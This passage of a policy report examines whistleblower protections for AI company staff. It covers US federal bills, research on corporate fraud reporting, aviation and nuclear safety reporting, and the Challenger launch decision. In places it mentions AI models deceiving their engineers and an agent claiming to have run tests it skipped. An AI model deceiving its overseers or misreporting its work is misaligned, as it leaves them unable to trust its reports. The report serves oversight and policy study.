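### The FRONTIER Act and state law

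Other federal bills could change what staff can report, even if they don't protect the staff. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which included whistleblower protections. They then split it into 11 bills. One, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. Saxena's list of these duties does not include protecting staff.

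The American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), which Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced in April 2026, includes support for AI whistleblowers, Broadband Breakfast reports. The whistleblower part probably draws on H.R. 3460, since both men back that bill and H.R. 8516 combines more than 20 earlier proposals. H.R. 8516 also had not received a markup by late November.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes an exception for state rules that protect minors.

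This would affect California staff indirectly. SB 53's ban on retaliation is employment law and might well survive. But staff who are not "covered employees" can report only a breach of law, such as a company's failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident. If that state duty disappeared, they would have to report a breach of the federal duty instead, which would help only if the federal definition of an incident also included deception that had not yet harmed anyone.

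Trahan has since moved towards keeping the state rules. An outline she published on 19 November would preempt only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her proposal would protect SB 53 more reliably if the final text specified how to compare a law that has a shorter deadline with one that has a broader definition of an incident.

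In October, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have displaced some state laws, including SB 53, which requires some disclosures about model deception. Anthropic had itself supplied many of the best public records of such deception. The draft would have given outside evaluators 72 hours to report imminent risks to the government. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would revise the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds.

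Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. An employee who reported the Hugging Face attack would therefore have struggled to show a violation, since the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

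The new Congress will be friendlier to such bills. Democrats will have a majority of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, where Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat. Coons, Klobuchar and Schatz will be in the majority party, but Grassley will lose his chairmanship. The White House may still be an obstacle. In February it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill whose measures included a right for whistleblowers to sue. Democrats will not have the two-thirds majority needed in each chamber to override a veto, so a reintroduced S. 1792 would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

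## What other industries show about whether reporting works

AI companies publish almost no figures on reports from staff, so nobody can yet measure whether a law like S. 1792 would reveal more cases of model deception. Economists have studied reports of fraud in other industries, and the aviation and nuclear power industries have run formal reporting systems for decades.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

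Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, while auditors exposed 10.5% and the SEC 7%.

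The study credited only whoever set off the scandal. For Enron, it credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the Enron whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the study may have credited the reporter, so the 17% figure probably understates how much employees contributed.

Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. That figure seems to describe about 14 people out of 17, because there were only 27 employee cases and more than a third of those whistleblowers hid their identity. Some may also have gone public because they had already lost their jobs.

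Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. The False Claims Act gives insiders 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, and the government pays many of the bills in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, against 14% in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues accounted for healthcare's heavier regulation and flatter hierarchies. They also found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. The average payout they report, $46.7 million, is based on only three settled cases.

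Rewards may also deter fraud. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis estimates that $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, almost $19 billion, according to *New Economic Study*, a summary on the law firm website whistleblower.law.

The finding that insiders see problems first should apply to AI companies, but rewards for reporting would be harder to copy. A court can decide whether a hospital billed for treatment it never gave, but no statute defines when a model's false statement is serious enough to justify rewarding the person who reports it. Because models deceive in only some runs, a researcher could also repeat a test until it produced a damning transcript. A reward scheme would have to account for how often the model deceives and under what conditions.

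### Whether protective laws change anything

Among exposed frauds, the share revealed by employees fell from 18% to 13% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened protection for whistleblowers in 2002. Dyck and colleagues take this as a sign that the protection did not encourage people to come forward. They suggest that keeping a job is of little help to someone whose colleagues shun them, and of no help if the company goes bankrupt.

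The figures only weakly support that conclusion. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which reduced the share left for everyone else. If the other groups had kept their relative sizes, employees' share would have fallen to about 14.6% anyway. Congress also changed the rules for auditors and the SEC at the same time, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of job protection alone.

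The Dodd-Frank Act both protected and rewarded whistleblowers. *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research that found companies' accounting became less aggressive as a result. The same researchers found that companies that lobbied over the programme had weaker internal reporting systems than companies that didn't. This is a reason to be sceptical when an employer argues that outside reporting would undermine its own channels. There is less evidence that protection works without rewards, and S. 1792 offers only protection.

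### What companies do after a report

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared companies that faced whistleblowing allegations with similar companies that did not. The accused companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years afterwards. Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference* describes the sample as 317 listed companies whose employees complained of retaliation to the Labor Department's safety agency between 2003 and 2010.

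Wilde's sample leaves out whistleblowers who never filed a retaliation complaint, as POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* points out. Employees may also be most likely to complain when a company is at its worst, in which case it would have improved somewhat anyway.

Wilde suggests that managers expect the SEC or another regulator to look at them more closely after a complaint. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that whistleblower involvement was associated with higher penalties, longer prison sentences for executives and a quicker start to enforcement. An AI company has less to fear, because few agencies could examine a model well enough to confirm a complaint that it deceives people.

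Reports that stay inside a company may help too. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They summarised an earlier version in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies that used their systems more (by one standard deviation, a typical gap between companies) had 6.9% fewer lawsuits pending over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. They did not have more whistleblowers going to regulators.

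This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker governance were less likely to use their systems actively. Still, the results make it hard to treat a large number of reports as a sign of a bad company. The two researchers write in a 2018 article on the website of NAVEX Global, which sells reporting hotlines, that many executive teams aim for zero reports, which they can achieve by not telling staff about the system.

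*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) cites a test of almost 250 companies' whistleblowing systems. The test found obstacles to reporting in 20% of cases, including disconnected phone lines and emails that bounced.

If an AI company announced that its anonymous channel had received only two reports all year, outsiders should ask whether staff know about the channel and trust it. Lawsuits would be a poor measure of whether the channel works, because when a model deceives its engineers, there is usually no victim who could sue.

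### Aviation: confidential reports and limited immunity

Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, wanted AI companies to run more like airports and nuclear plants. American aviation has collected reports of mistakes and near misses through NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA asked NASA to run it because pilots would not trust an agency that could also punish them.

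A report works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes an incident to NASA, often one that they caused.
2. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots, study the report and remove anything that identifies a person or company.
3. NASA alerts the FAA and the industry to hazards and keeps the report for research.
4. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, the person who reported it can usually escape a penalty.

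The FAA regulation *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the agency from using the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. CFI Notebook's guide for pilots, also titled *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, lists the conditions for the waiver in the last step. The person must have reported to NASA within 10 days and have had no violation in the previous five years, and the incident must not involve a deliberate violation or reveal a lack of competence.

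NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received more than 106,000 reports in 2023, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. But NASA (2017) stresses that this is not a whistleblowing system. It collects weak signals for learning and holds nobody to account. Its success shows that people will admit their own mistakes when it is safe, which is different from accusing an employer.

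A similar body for AI could collect minor cases of deception from several companies, such as an agent that claims to have run tests it skipped. No law requires companies to report most of these, and a pattern across companies might matter more than any single case.

AI companies would find it hard to reproduce two features of the aviation system, anonymity and immunity. Removing names from a report hides a pilot among the thousands who fly similar routes, but it can't hide one of the few people testing an unreleased model. The FAA can offer immunity because it controls the penalty, whereas AI staff mostly fear their employers, so the employers would have to make the promise. For example, a company could agree not to discipline on-call staff who report within 10 days that they wrongly let a test continue. If OpenAI's staff had been given that assurance, the company might have learned more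 quickly after the Hugging Face attack what they had seen in May.

The FAA can also act on what it learns, since it inspects airlines and can ground aircraft. An AI reporting body not backed by a regulator could only publish its findings.

### Nuclear power: a formal right to disagree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for staff who think the agency is making a technical mistake. They are expected to raise it with a supervisor first. If the decision is still in draft, they can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a differing professional opinion, which NRC (2015) defines as a conscientious judgement that differs from an established view, practice or decision. Contractors can file one too.

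In one case, someone at the NRC filed an objection on 6 October 2008 to how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling. On 4 November, Eric Leeds, who headed the office that regulates reactors, appointed three people to review the objection (Leeds 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). The case was under appeal by July 2009, and the agency released the papers in June 2010 (NRC 2010).

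Managers have a lot of influence over the outcome. In a later case about the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, an employee objected to letting a reactor run for weeks with one of its emergency generators out of service. The employee had one candidate on the panel and management chose the other three, according to *NRC's Decision Making*, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the agency. Most of the panel sided with management. But the panel also made 18 observations about how the agency had handled the request, one of which recommended clearer guidance, so the objection had some effect even though it failed.

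Current and former insiders also want improvements. NRC staff have gathered common complaints about the procedures and drafted changes, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) devoted part of a session to them at its June 2025 workshop of former commissioners and staff.

This kind of panel review suits disputes over deception better than a fraud hotline does, because the person filing doesn't have to accuse anyone of breaking a rule. In the case of the researcher whose team lead blamed a logging fault, a panel could examine the transcripts, give written reasons for its decision and allow an appeal. OpenAI's review of safety concerns doesn't go that far.

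The nuclear procedure is slow, though. The 2008 case took up to nine months to reach an appeal, and AI companies often release several models in that time. NRC (2023) added a "rapid resolution process", which an AI company would need from the start. The company would also struggle to find neutral reviewers, since most of its experts own equity and many helped train the model, whereas the NRC's staff don't profit when a reactor stays open. The agency's papers can also become public, while a company could keep the dispute secret.

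### Challenger: a warning that stopped halfway up

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised the night before against launching.

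The engineers knew the forecast temperature at launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch, a year earlier, had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had leaked past the first seal and left jet-black soot. They believed cold rubber would seal more slowly and recommended not launching below 53°F.

The Thiokol engineers' evidence against launching Challenger was ambiguous. Someone on the conference call pointed out that soot had also appeared after a launch at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, replied that an earlier cold launch had left more soot and that it was blacker. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful launches under the existing rules.

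Another NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's team left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague argued again for a delay, then gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch.

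Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove the boosters were ready, but that evening its engineers had to prove the boosters would fail. When the call resumed, a NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

The warning went no further up NASA's chain of command. Reinartz's deputy had suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided not to, as he confirmed to the commission. Later that night, he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters but didn't mention the seals. Mulloy said that managers at his level had resolved the matter and that no launch rule had been broken. Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and Jesse Moore, the senior official responsible for the flight, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

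They had also missed earlier signs. Mulloy had waived a launch restriction on the seals for six flights in a row without their knowledge. Damage to the seals didn't count as an "anomaly", so it never entered the log that Aldrich's office reviewed.

The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known everything. Thomas said he would have waited for warmer weather. Both judgements came after the disaster, when it was easy to see which warning mattered. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich directly that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, he took this as a concern and not as a request to stop. Better escalation would have given the engineers a much better chance of preventing the launch, but they might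 still have failed.

NASA's managers passed on the outcome of the argument but not the argument itself, and the same could easily happen at an AI company. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard from them at about 7 p.m. the night before the Challenger launch that Thiokol had raised a concern. At 5 a.m. they told him that the two sides had resolved it. A company could prevent this by sending the original recommendation, with the names of those who still disagree, to whoever approves a release.

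Thiokol's engineers had a physical explanation and a temperature limit that a manager could apply. The rate at which a model deceives people depends on the prompt and the task, and no rate marks the point where it becomes unsafe. But an AI researcher can collect more evidence much faster. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved, and couldn't get it overnight. A researcher who can't yet quantify a model's deception could run the model another thousand times by morning, so a manager has less excuse for refusing a short delay.

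The public learned about the Thiokol call because the space shuttle Challenger exploded. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had argued against the launch, told the commission investigating the accident about the call, according to the Online Ethics Center. If an AI company releases a model over its researchers' objections and nothing visibly goes wrong, there may never be an inquiry that uncovers their objections.
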